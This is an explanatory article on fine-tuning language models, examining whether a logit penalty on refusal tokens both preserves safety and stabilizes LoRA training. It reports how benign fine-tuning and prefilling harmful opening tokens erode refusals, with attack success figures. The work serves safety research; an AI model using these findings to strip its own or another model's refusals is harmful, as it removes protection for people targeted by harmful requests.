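# Whether safety constraints and training stability share a mechanism in fine-tuning

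## Background: logits, fine-tuning and what "stability" means

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a smaller set of examples, usually to adapt it to one task or one kind of user. Most chat models have already had safety training, which teaches them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with fraud. Later fine-tuning tends to weaken those refusals. It can also be unstable, with accuracy that collapses at one setting or varies widely from run to run. *Guardrails in Logit Space* (Bach and Tran, 2026) reported that a small constraint called safety token regularization helped with both problems. It penalizes the model for moving the scores of a few refusal-related words away from their original values. Why a single constraint might help with both is still unsettled.

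### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. That score is the token's logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

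As a toy example, a model about to begin a reply might have a vocabulary of three tokens. "I" might start a refusal ("I cannot help with that"), "Sure" might start a compliant answer, and "The" could start almost anything.

| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Logit after one step toward "Sure" | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 1.33 | 0.362 |
| Sure | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 1.76 | 0.551 |
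| The | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | −0.09 | 0.087 |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 7, 6 and 5 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0, so adding the same number to every logit at a position (a common shift) doesn't change what the model writes.

The error in training, called the loss, is usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If the training example says the reply begins with "Sure", the loss here is −ln 0.245, or about 1.41. If the correct token were "I", the loss would be 0.41. A model that gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. The loss for a whole answer is typically the average over its tokens.

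The last two columns of the table show what a training step does. For cross-entropy, the gradient at each logit (the direction and rate at which the loss rises) is the predicted probability minus the target probability. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) builds on this formula. With "Sure" as the target, the gradient is 0.665 for "I", −0.755 for "Sure" and 0.090 for "The". Subtracting these values from the logits raises "Sure" and lowers the other two, and the loss drops from 1.41 to 0.60.

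Training changes logits indirectly by adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers used to compute the logits. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a training step that makes "Sure" more likely at the start of an answer about cooking can also make it more likely at the start of an answer about fraud.

### Fine-tuning, learning rate and LoRA

In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with a desired answer. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the task as a search for a change Δθ to the starting weights θ that minimizes

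Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where sᵢ is the system prompt (the standing instructions), uᵢ the user's message and aᵢ the desired answer. Unless the dataset happens to contain refusals, no term in that sum rewards the model for keeping them.

The training algorithm approaches the minimum in small steps. In its plainest form, gradient descent, each step subtracts the gradient times a number η, the learning rate:

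θ(next) = θ(now) − η × gradient

The toy example above used a learning rate of 1 on the logits, but a typical rate for full fine-tuning of a model's weights is nearer 0.00002. Too large a rate makes the step overshoot, so that training becomes erratic or diverges, while too small a rate leaves the model short of a good solution. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in classical theory, the best rate is inversely proportional to the sharpness of the loss, which is its steepest curvature at the current weights.

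Updating every weight of a large model is expensive. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of them. If a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, with LoRA the layer computes

h = Wx + (α/r) BAx

Here A is a short, wide matrix with r rows, B is a tall, narrow one with r columns, and r is called the rank. The update to W is B times A, multiplied by a scaling factor α/r, where α is a constant that the user picks. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when fine-tuning begins. For a square W with 4,096 rows, a rank of 16 leaves 131,072 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million, which is less than one per cent. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reported a 10,000-fold cut in trainable parameters for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model.

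A higher rank r lets the update BA represent a wider range of changes. It also reduces the scaling factor α/r if α stays fixed, so doubling r halves the factor. This makes the rank and the learning rate hard to study separately, and *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* starts from the observation that the best learning rate changes with the rank.

### What harmless data does to refusal

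Qi and colleagues are usually cited for the finding that fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the data contain nothing harmful. They took two safety-trained chat models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and fine-tuned each for one pass over Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, had GPT-4 score the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and counted the share that got a 5. That share rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The Llama run followed Meta's official recipe, so its increase is hard to blame on reckless settings.

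Newer models have the same problem. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 random Alpaca examples for 25 training steps (five passes in batches of 20). The attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer, rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, also fell, but by much less, from 68.6% to 55.0%. With LoRA, the attack success rate was only 2.4% after the same 100 examples, but it reached 44.8% after 5,000 examples.

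The content of the data seems to matter more than the mechanics of fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) replaced the human-written answers in two harmless datasets with the model's own, then fine-tuned on those. Harmfulness rose only slightly by the end of training, while it rose much more with the original answers.

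### Four things that papers call stability

Losing refusal is one way for fine-tuning to be "unstable". The word has at least three other meanings in the literature, and the intended one is rarely specified.

In the most literal sense, a training run is stable if its loss goes down without spiking or diverging. *Straight to Zero* (2025), a study of learning-rate schedules for training models from scratch, trained a small model of 111 million parameters with five different random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's chance elements). The runs differed very little, except when the learning rate was held constant at its highest value. At that setting, the loss sometimes spiked partway through, and some runs never properly recovered. This kind of instability is visible in the loss curve, without testing the model on anything.

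In a second usage, a method is stable if its final accuracy stays high when the user changes the learning rate or the rank. Bach and Tran mostly mean this, since their evidence is that ordinary LoRA lost accuracy at higher ranks while their constrained version held up. A method can be unstable in this sense even if its loss curve looks normal throughout training. Its accuracy can also collapse at one learning rate and be excellent at another, in which case the collapse is more a property of combining that method with that learning rate than of the method itself.

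Stability can also refer to variance, the spread of results when only the seed changes. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, measure it as the standard deviation of final performance over a training algorithm's randomness. This spread can exceed published effects. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained one LoRA configuration three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed, which set the initial values of LoRA's A matrix and the order of the data. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That range of 7.7 points was larger than every difference between training recipes that they had been interpreting. They calculated that confirming the largest of those differences, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 seeds per recipe.

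Standard deviation is a rather coarse measure of instability, as *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* (2023) points out. It mixes runs that failed outright with runs that merely differ. *Adaptive Fine-Tuning of Transformer-Based Language Models for Named Entity Recognition* (2022) proposes first counting the share of runs that converged, then computing the spread only among those. Similar overall scores can also hide different behaviour. When Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned an older model, RoBERTa-large, with five seeds on a word-meaning task, accuracy had a standard deviation of under three points, yet any two runs disagreed on about a fifth of the individual items. Some papers also use "stability" for the spread of accuracy across tasks, which is a different quantity because a model can be good at one task and bad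 at another in the same way on every run.

The last usage is retention, meaning that the model keeps doing what it did before fine-tuning, including refusing harmful requests and answering general knowledge questions. Retention is hard to measure because the test has to distinguish a model that has stopped refusing from one that has stopped making sense. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions and found that it answered harmful prompts with single characters, as though they too were multiple choice. An automated safety classifier marked many of those replies unsafe, but the problem it had detected was a loss of coherence.

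Evidence for one of these four is not evidence for another, because experiments have found that one can hold while another fails. In the LoRA runs of Guo and colleagues on 5,000 examples, task accuracy mostly held, with MMLU falling only from 68.6% to 65.3%, but refusal did not, and attack success rose to 44.8%. A recipe can also damage safety repeatably. Fraser and colleagues found that harmfulness rose substantially in every combination of model and dataset, over all five seeds, although the amount varied, and one set-up's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's experiments, all three runs reasoned in Greek throughout, including one whose accuracy had dropped by nearly eight points.

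When two kinds of instability occur together, it is easy to mistake which one causes the other. Some earlier researchers suspected that BERT, a Google language model from 2018, was erratic to fine-tune because it forgot its original training. Mosbach and colleagues found more forgetting in the failed runs, but those runs had not learned the new task either. Their training loss had stayed near 0.69, the value expected from guessing between two labels, and the gradients in the lower layers had nearly vanished. They concluded that the failed optimization caused the forgetting. They also found that runs with almost the same training loss could differ noticeably in accuracy on held-out data, so a smooth loss curve does not guarantee a small spread in accuracy across seeds.

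### What would count as a shared mechanism

Two outcomes share a mechanism if the constraint changes one quantity, such as the size of the logits or how far the weights have moved, and that quantity causes both outcomes. Showing this requires evidence that the constraint changes the quantity, and that changing the quantity without the constraint affects both refusal and whichever kind of stability is being studied. If the quantity is the common cause, cancelling the constraint's effect on it should also remove both benefits.

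*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* provides a useful model for the second step. It reports that fine-tuning with LoRA adds prominent new directions to the weight matrices, called intruder dimensions, and that full fine-tuning does not. To test whether these directions cause forgetting, the paper scales them down after training. The model recovered much of its fit to the original training text, and its performance on the new task barely changed. The directions therefore caused much of the forgetting and contributed little to the new skill. This kind of intervention can separate two outcomes that plotting one against the other could not.

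A constraint could also produce the two benefits through separate mechanisms. It might preserve refusal by keeping the opening words of a refusal likely on harmful prompts, and stabilize training because any extra penalty somewhat restrains the weight updates. In that case, it should be possible to find a variant of the constraint that keeps one benefit and loses the other. If the mechanism is shared, a quite different method that changes the same quantity by the same amount should produce both benefits.

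The double benefit, to accuracy and refusal, may instead come from a poorly tuned baseline. If researchers run ordinary LoRA at too high a learning rate, it loses both accuracy and refusal. Almost anything that shrinks the updates will then beat it on both, and simply lowering the learning rate might have done the same. Baselines in this field are often set badly enough to make this a real concern. Thinking Machines, a company that sells fine-tuning as a service, warns in its *LoRA Primer* that LoRA typically needs about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, and that people who carry over the old rate wrongly conclude that LoRA works poorly. Lee and colleagues reviewed 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate. When they tuned it for nine variants and plain LoRA, the peak results of all ten methods were within one or two percentage points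 of each other.

Lee and colleagues measured task performance but not refusal, so their result is evidence about only one of the two possible benefits. Testing for both would require tuning the learning rate separately for the constrained and unconstrained methods at every rank, running enough seeds to distinguish an effect from noise, and measuring refusal and accuracy on the same fine-tuned models.

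## The result to explain: safety token regularization

Bach and Tran took the tokens for their penalty ("I", "cannot" and "can't") from the stock phrases that safety-trained models use to refuse. In April 2026 they reported that the penalty preserved refusal, as intended. They were surprised to find that it also raised accuracy, by more than 16 points at one LoRA rank.

### The penalty

Safety token regularization (STR) uses two models, the one in training and a frozen copy of the starting model. Both read the same training text, and at each position both compute a logit for every chosen token. The loss at that position is

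L = cross-entropy + λ Σₛ (zₛ − zₛ⁰)²

where zₛ is the current logit of safety token s, zₛ⁰ is its logit in the starting model, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

In the toy example above, one training step toward "Sure" lowered the logit of "I" from 2 to about 1.33. With λ = 1, the penalty is now 0.44 and its gradient on the logit is 2λ(z − z⁰), or −1.33. The cross-entropy gradient, which pushes "I" down, is only 0.36, so the next step would raise "I" again. The two gradients cancel when the logit has fallen by p/(2λ), where p is the token's probability. Since p is at most 1, the logit of a safety token that is never the correct answer can't settle more than 0.5 below its original value at λ = 1, or 0.25 at λ = 2. This limit assumes that each logit can move independently. In a real model the logits depend on the same weights, so the limit is only a guide.

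The penalty does not directly limit the other logits, so the logit for "Sure" can still rise above the logit for "I". *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) describes a related method that constrains the probabilities of safety tokens instead of their raw logits, with stronger constraints on the more safety-relevant tokens.

Bach and Tran compute the penalty on the training data. If the data are recipes, the penalty holds the logit of "I" in place while the model writes recipes. No harmful prompt is involved, so any protection for refusal has to carry over to harmful prompts through the shared weights. This makes it more plausible that STR restrains the model in general, which could also affect accuracy.

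The STR experiments used a separately chosen λ for each dataset, including Alpaca, which is harmless, and PureBad, which pairs harmful requests with compliant answers. Preserving refusal with the penalty is harder on PureBad because the training data directly teaches compliance, whereas on Alpaca the loss of refusal is a side effect. Choosing λ by dataset also gives STR an adjustable setting that plain LoRA lacks.

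STR adds a modest amount of computation. With Llama-2-7b-chat at rank 32 and a batch size of 16, a training step took 435 milliseconds with plain LoRA, 581 with STR (about a third longer), and 725 with DoRA, which Bach and Tran used as a second baseline. DoRA is a variant of LoRA that Liu, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DoRA* (2024). It splits each weight matrix into a magnitude and a direction, then trains the magnitude directly and uses LoRA for the direction.

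### The effect on safety

Constraining a single token was enough to restore most of the lost refusals. Bach and Tran tested "I" and "cannot" separately, at two values of λ. They also measured the evaluation loss, the cross-entropy on held-out examples of the target data.

| Constrained token | λ | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain LoRA) | – | 16.7% |
| "I" | 1 | 2.9% |
| "cannot" | 1 | 3.1% |
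| "I" | 2 | 0.58% |
| "cannot" | 2 | 1.9% |

All five attack success rates are consistent with a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests. If that was the test, plain LoRA gave 87 unsafe answers, and the constrained models gave 15, 16, 3 and 10. The results for "I" and "cannot" at λ = 1 would then differ by one prompt, which is weak evidence about which word is better to constrain. The drop from 87 to 15 or 16 is much too large to attribute to the choice of prompts.

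The penalty raised evaluation loss slightly, from 0.79 with plain LoRA to 0.80 or 0.81. At 0.81, the model gives the correct token about 2% less probability, in relative terms, on a typical position. Bach and Tran describe the target performance as comparable, which seems fair. Still, the constrained models fitted the new data slightly worse, so these runs show no sign that the penalty benefits training.

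In Bach and Tran's larger safety comparison, the baseline figures for Llama-2-7b-chat on Alpaca are identical to those in *SaLoRA* (2025), which proposed a different way to preserve safety by keeping LoRA's updates out of directions that matter for harmful prompts. Plain LoRA has a harmful response rate of 23.7% at rank 16 and 31.7% at rank 32 in both papers. Bach and Tran presumably copied these numbers instead of training the baselines again. This is common practice, but the comparison is sound only if their own runs matched the original training and evaluation setup. *SaLoRA* trained for one pass at a learning rate of 0.0002, tested on 30% of AdvBench, and used Meta's Llama Guard 3 classifier as the judge.

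Bach and Tran also seem to have copied the wrong row for Llama-3.1. Their LoRA figures, 13.8% and 14.5%, match the ones in *SaLoRA* for PiSSA, another LoRA variant. The original LoRA figures were lower, at 11.7% and 8.7%. The error makes plain LoRA look somewhat less safe than it was, but it doesn't affect the table above, where the drop in attack success is far larger.

### The effect on accuracy

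The main stability result comes from fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-chat on Commonsense-15k, a set of about 15,000 questions with short answers. The test score is the average accuracy over eight collections of questions, which *LLM-Adapters* (2023) used with a larger training set, Commonsense170K. In three of these collections, the model answers yes/no questions (BoolQ), picks which of two solutions to a physical problem would work (PIQA), or picks which of four endings best continues a passage (HellaSwag). Commonsense170K includes the training portions of the test collections, so a model can score much higher by learning the expected answer format.

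| Method | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 66.8% | 50.8% | 54.8% |
| LoRA with STR | 67.8% | 67.5% | 70.8% |
| Difference (points) | 1.0 | 16.7 | 16.0 |

The one-point gain at rank 16 is well within the range that changing the seed can produce. The gains at ranks 32 and 64 are much larger, but the seed could still matter there if it determines whether a run collapses, as it did with BERT in the experiments by Mosbach and colleagues. Rank 32 did worse than rank 64, so the damage doesn't simply grow with rank.

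The drop from 66.8% to 50.8% can't come from one bad task, because a 16-point fall in an average of eight scores means a total loss of 128 points, and a single task can lose at most 100. Bach and Tran plot the eight scores at rank 32 and find a smaller spread with STR than with LoRA or DoRA. They call this stability "across multiple runs" in the caption but refer to variance across tasks in the text. The plot measures variance across tasks, so it can't show whether another run of plain LoRA would have collapsed in the same way.

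Other researchers have trained plain LoRA on similar data without a collapse. *SaLoRA* used the same model and also Commonsense-15k, and plain LoRA's accuracy rose with rank, from 59.2% to 60.5% to 62.8%. DoRA's rose too, from 61.3% to 63.5%. These scores are well below Bach and Tran's 66.8% at rank 16, so the two set-ups must have differed. *ChainDoRA* (2026) comes closer to the recipe that Bach and Tran cite. It fine-tuned an older model, LLaMA-7B, at rank 32 on 14,999 examples drawn from Commonsense170K, with three passes over the data. Plain LoRA averaged 69.9% on seven of the eight tasks (HellaSwag was missing). The batch size was 4, so the model was updated about 11,000 times, four times as many as with a batch of 16. However, training ended by restoring the checkpoint that did best on validation data, which could have hidden a late collapse.

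Accuracy also varied widely with rank in *DoRA*, whose settings Bach and Tran say they follow. On LLaMA-7B, plain LoRA scored 39.5% at rank 4, 40.7% at rank 8, 70.9% at rank 16, 74.7% at rank 32 and 65.8% at rank 64. Most of the drop from rank 32 to rank 64 came from HellaSwag, where accuracy fell from 78.1% to 17.6%, while most other tasks barely changed. So plain LoRA can fail on this benchmark outside Bach and Tran's experiments too. But the failures occur at different ranks in different papers, and rank 32, where Bach and Tran's LoRA did worst, was the best rank in *DoRA*. This pattern suggests a fragile training recipe more than a general rule about high ranks.

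Some of these scores are too low to be explained by lost knowledge alone. HellaSwag's questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, well above 17.6%. The scoring rule may explain the gap. *ChainDoRA*, which builds on the public DoRA code, looks for the first valid label in the model's output (such as "true" or "answer2") and counts an output with no valid label as wrong. A correct answer in the wrong form therefore gets no credit. If Bach and Tran scored their models the same way, part of plain LoRA's collapse could be due to answers in the wrong format.

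Users have also reported problems with the code that the DoRA code is based on. Its public bug list, AGI-Edgerunners' *Issues*, includes a 2023 complaint from someone who couldn't reproduce the accuracies on the eight datasets and a 2024 report of a possible bug in how the evaluation handles batch size. Neither report shows that Bach and Tran's numbers are wrong. To create the gap in their table, a scoring fault would have to lower plain LoRA's scores at ranks 32 and 64 and leave STR's mostly unaffected. That could happen if STR's models followed the expected answer format more reliably, but then the benefit would be narrower than general training stability. Counting each model's invalid answers would show how much of the gap is due to format.

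### Learning tasks in sequence

In a second accuracy experiment, Bach and Tran trained Llama-2-7b-chat on five of the tasks one after another, using only the current task's data at each step. They then tested the final model on all five. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Method | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 73.3% | 71.8% | 69.3% | 75.0% |
| DoRA | 73.5% | 51.3% | 43.5% | 21.1% |
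| LoRA with STR | 74.6% | 72.0% | 72.8% | 76.4% |

Plain LoRA reached 73.3% here at rank 32, but scored 50.8% at the same rank on Commonsense-15k, so a high rank is not enough to cause the collapse. Unlike the Commonsense-15k experiment, this one trained on each task separately, made one pass over the data instead of the DoRA recipe's three, and left out three test collections, including HellaSwag. The missing collections probably explain little of the gap, since leaving the same three out of plain LoRA's rank-32 result in *SaLoRA* would raise its average only from 60.5% to 62.1%. The number of passes, the mixing of tasks and chance all remain possible causes.

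Bach and Tran conclude that both LoRA and DoRA become unstable as the rank increases. The table supports this for DoRA, but only weakly for LoRA, whose best average came at the highest rank. Plain LoRA did have isolated failures. For example, at rank 128 it scored 48.1% on SIQA, a set of questions about social situations, where STR scored 74.6%.

These isolated failures account for STR's entire lead over LoRA. Without SIQA, LoRA would be ahead by about two points at rank 128. It would also be ahead by 0.1 to 1.3 points without WinoGrande (a test of what a pronoun or gap in a sentence refers to) at rank 32, or without BoolQ at ranks 64 and 256. Dropping the worst task after seeing the results biases the comparison toward LoRA, and a method that reliably avoided such failures would be useful. But with only one reported score per task and rank, it is hard to tell a reliable advantage from a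 few unlucky LoRA runs.

DoRA did far worse. At rank 256 it averaged 21.1%, about half of what guessing would achieve on these five tasks, and it scored 5.7% on BoolQ's yes/no questions. Forgetting earlier tasks doesn't explain this well. DoRA scored only 22.9% on ARC-c, a set of hard science questions, against 67.0% for plain LoRA. ARC-c comes last in Bach and Tran's list of tasks, so if the list follows the training order, DoRA failed on the task it had just been trained on.

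DoRA's collapse may partly reflect a learning rate that didn't suit the higher ranks. For the commonsense tasks, *DoRA* lists a rate of 0.0002 for Llama-2-7B at ranks 16 and 32, and no setting for higher ranks. Liu and colleagues advise users to start DoRA at a slightly lower rate than LoRA. Of the three methods *CeRA* (2026) compared, DoRA was the most sensitive to the learning rate, and its best rate changed with rank. The collapse is therefore weak evidence that unconstrained fine-tuning in general needs something like STR.

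### The two benefits appear in different experiments

On Commonsense-15k, where STR raised accuracy by 16 points, attack success was already between 0% and 0.19%, which is at most one unsafe answer in 520 prompts, so the penalty had practically no safety loss to prevent. In the comparison where STR cut attack success from 16.7% to 3.1% or less, the evaluation loss got slightly worse. Neither experiment shows the penalty preventing both problems in the same model.

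Plain LoRA's accuracy collapsed on Commonsense-15k without a measured loss of refusal. In the other comparison, its refusals weakened while it fitted the target data well. These results count against the simplest version of a shared mechanism, in which one quantity grows during fine-tuning and damages accuracy and refusal together. A more complicated version could still be true. For example, the same quantity might affect different abilities depending on the data, or refusal might fail at a different threshold from accuracy.

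The near-zero attack success rate may reflect a model that has stopped producing sensible answers and so can't help with a harmful request. On the other hand, *SaLoRA* measured harmful response rates of 5.8% to 8.5% after training plain LoRA on the same dataset, up from 0% for the starting model, which suggests some safety loss. But its judge was an automated classifier, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that such a classifier can label meaningless short answers as unsafe. Reading a sample of the replies would help to distinguish refusal, compliance and nonsense.

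In their most informative control, Bach and Tran replaced the refusal-related tokens with randomly chosen ones. When they fine-tuned Llama-2 on Alpaca, constraining the random tokens also made the model safer than plain LoRA did. They suggest that keeping token-level information from the original model may help preserve its safety, but they say the mechanism is uncertain. The result means that some of STR's safety benefit doesn't depend on choosing refusal-related tokens. This fits the idea that the penalty keeps the whole model closer to its original state.

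Running the same control on Commonsense-15k would have tested the stability claim directly. If random tokens had restored accuracy at ranks 32 and 64, the link to refusal would be incidental, and STR would be one of many possible regularizers. If only the refusal tokens had worked, the result would be much stranger, because those words have no obvious role in answering multiple-choice questions.

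### Measurements that are missing

The largest gap is the lack of a learning-rate sweep. Bach and Tran did not tune the rate separately for each method and rank, so plain LoRA at rank 32 might have reached 67% at a lower rate without any penalty. There is some reason to doubt this. The rate in *DoRA* was meant for DoRA, which its creators think needs a lower rate than LoRA, so it shouldn't be especially high for plain LoRA. *ChainDoRA* also shows that LoRA can tolerate the same rate at the same rank on a similar amount of data. But the model, batch size and choice of checkpoint were different, so only a sweep on Bach and Tran's own set-up could rule out the learning rate as the explanation.

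They also don't report the size of the logits or gradients during training, or the curvature of the loss. Without these, it is impossible to tell what went wrong in the collapsed runs. The output logits might have drifted to extreme values, the updates might have been too large for the local curvature, or the model might have trained normally and then answered in a form that the scoring code rejected. Each would leave a different trace in the training records, but the final accuracy could be the same.

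Finally, Bach and Tran did not compare safety token regularization with z-loss, the standard penalty on the softmax denominator, which keeps output logits in range without referring to the starting model or to any particular word. If z-loss had rescued accuracy but not refusal, the result would suggest two mechanisms. If it had rescued both, logit drift would be a much stronger candidate for a shared mechanism. No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment, with or without these additions.

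## Which part of a logit change affects refusal

STR penalizes changes in raw logits, but whether a model refuses depends only on its probabilities. Some logit changes leave every probability unchanged, so a large STR penalty doesn't necessarily mean that refusal is at risk. A penalty of zero doesn't mean that refusal is safe, either.

### Common shift and relative logits

Any change in the logits at one position has two parts. The common shift is the average change over the whole vocabulary. The change in relative logits is what remains for each token after subtracting that average. Suppose fine-tuning moves the logits of "I", "Sure" and "The" in the toy example from 2, 1 and 0 to 1, 3 and 2. The changes are −1, +2 and +2, so the common shift is +1 and the relative logits change by −2, +1 and +1. The logit of "I" fell by 3 relative to "Sure", because it dropped by 1 while the logit of "Sure"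 rose by 2.

Adding a common shift c to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, because it multiplies every exponential by e^c and that factor cancels. *AutoTool* (2025), a paper on how models choose software tools, proves the converse, that two sets of logits give the same probabilities only if they differ by a common shift. Any change in relative logits therefore changes at least one probability.

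Cross-entropy depends on the logits only through the probabilities, so it is flat along a common shift. Its slope in that direction is the sum of the gradient's entries, which is zero because the predicted and target probabilities both add up to 1. The curvature is zero too. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-Driven Learning*, start from the loss's matrix of second derivatives, diag(p) − ppᵀ, and show that the curvature along any direction v is

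vᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)v = Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ² − (Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ)²

This is the variance of v across tokens, with each token weighted by its probability. A common shift has the same value for every token, so its variance is zero. Raising "I" alone from the toy example's original logits gives a curvature of 0.665 × 0.335, or 0.22.

Cross-entropy has no slope or curvature along a common shift of the logits, so it never corrects one. Chen and colleagues point out that random noise in training, or weight decay (a routine shrinking of the weights), can therefore move the average logit a long way without changing the loss.

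The cancellation also holds in real models. In *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) subtracted the same vector from every row of a model's output matrix, which shifts all the logits at a position equally. They measured the KL divergence between the old and new predictions, which is a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. For models with an ordinary output layer, it was about a billionth or less. Gemma 4 needed a correction because it applies a tanh function to its logits before the softmax, so a shift made before the tanh changes some tokens' logits more than others. The Llama models in the STR experiments don't apply a tanh to their logits.

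### From a logit change to a refusal rate

Huang and colleagues' paper, which supplied the gradient formula above, also has a theorem that links logit changes to refusal. It uses an alignment score S, the probability that the model gives an aligned answer, averaged over prompts. If the prompts are harmful and only refusals count as aligned, S is the refusal rate. For a small change Δz in the logits at one position, Huang and colleagues prove that

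ΔS ≈ π⁺π⁻ (π̃⁺ − π̃⁻) · Δz

Here π⁺ is the probability, given the text so far, that the answer will be a refusal, and π⁻ is 1 − π⁺. The vector π̃⁺ is the next-token distribution among answers that end up refusing, and π̃⁻ is the corresponding distribution among answers that end up complying. The full theorem sums this expression over all positions and all possible beginnings of the answer, weighting each beginning by its probability.

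To prove this, let qᵢ be the chance of a refusal if the next token is i, so that π⁺ = Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ. A small change in the probabilities changes the refusal rate by Σᵢ qᵢΔpᵢ. Under softmax, Δpᵢ ≈ pᵢ(Δzᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼΔzⱼ). Substituting this into the sum gives each token's logit change a weight of pᵢ(qᵢ − π⁺). By Bayes' rule, this weight equals π⁺π⁻(π̃ᵢ⁺ − π̃ᵢ⁻).

In the toy example, suppose "I" always leads to a refusal, "Sure" never does, and "The" does half the time. The model then refuses 71% of the time.

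| Token | Probability | Chance of refusal afterwards | Share among refusals | Share among compliant answers | Weight of its logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.665 | 1 | 0.937 | 0 | +0.193 |
| Sure | 0.245 | 0 | 0 | 0.845 | −0.174 |
| The | 0.090 | 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.155 | −0.019 |

Raising the logit of "I" by 0.1 would raise the refusal rate by about 1.9 percentage points, and lowering the logit of "Sure" by the same amount would raise it by 1.7 points.

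The weights add up to zero because π̃⁺ and π̃⁻ are probability distributions, which each add up to 1. Adding the same constant to every logit therefore doesn't change the refusal rate. The theorem is an approximation for small changes, but this result is exact for shifts of any size because a common shift leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The approximation can fail badly for changes in relative logits. Suppose a model chooses between two openings, and the refusing one's logit is higher by 6, so the model refuses 99.75% of the time. If the two logits become equal, the formula predicts a drop of about 1.5 percentage points, but the refusal rate actually falls to 50%. The factor π⁺π⁻ is tiny when the model nearly always refuses and largest when refusal and compliance are equally likely. The refusal rate can therefore barely change at first as the relative logits shift, then fall quickly.

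The theorem takes the logit change at a harmful prompt as given. To connect it to training, Huang and colleagues use a matrix K that describes how far a training step on one text moves the logits at another. In the simplest case, where K is the identity matrix and the answer is one token long, a step with learning rate η toward a target distribution t changes the refusal rate by

ΔS ≈ η π⁺π⁻ [(π̃⁺ − π̃⁻) · t − π⁺ Σᵢ(π̃ᵢ⁺)² + π⁻ Σᵢ(π̃ᵢ⁻)²]

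If the data are unrelated to refusal, the term with t is near zero. For a model that nearly always refuses, the term with π⁺ then dominates, and it is negative. So harmless data can lower the refusal rate by moving probability away from the model's usual opening. The sum Σᵢ(π̃ᵢ⁺)² is 1 if every refusal begins with the same token and smaller if the first token varies, so fine-tuning should reduce refusals more easily when they share an opening.

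Huang and colleagues tested that prediction by using four datasets to teach pretrained models to refuse. The datasets ranged from one fixed template to refusals in many styles. They then fine-tuned the models again, either on harmful answers or on Alpaca. Starting from the same safety rate, models that had learned more uniform refusals lost them faster in both cases. This supports the theory only indirectly, because π̃⁺, π̃⁻ and K are too large to measure in a real language model.

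### Why a few opening tokens matter so much

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, traced much of refusal to the first few words of an answer. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot".

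The opposite intervention also worked. When they started the chat model's answer with the first five tokens of a harmful reply, it went on to give a harmful answer 42.1% of the time, and with ten tokens, 51.5% of the time. They also measured the KL divergence between the chat model and the pretrained one at each token of harmful answers, and found that it was much larger at the first few tokens than later.

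Huang and colleagues' formula helps explain why early positions matter, because only the first few positions combine a probable beginning with an uncertain outcome. Once an answer has begun with "I cannot", a refusal is almost certain, so the factor π⁺π⁻ is near zero and later logits hardly matter. After "Sure, here is", the outcome may still be open, but a safety-trained model rarely begins an answer that way. Huang and colleagues attribute the importance of early positions to the weight on each beginning, since a longer beginning is less probable than a shorter one. This can't be the whole explanation, because the weights of all possible beginnings add up to 1 at every position.

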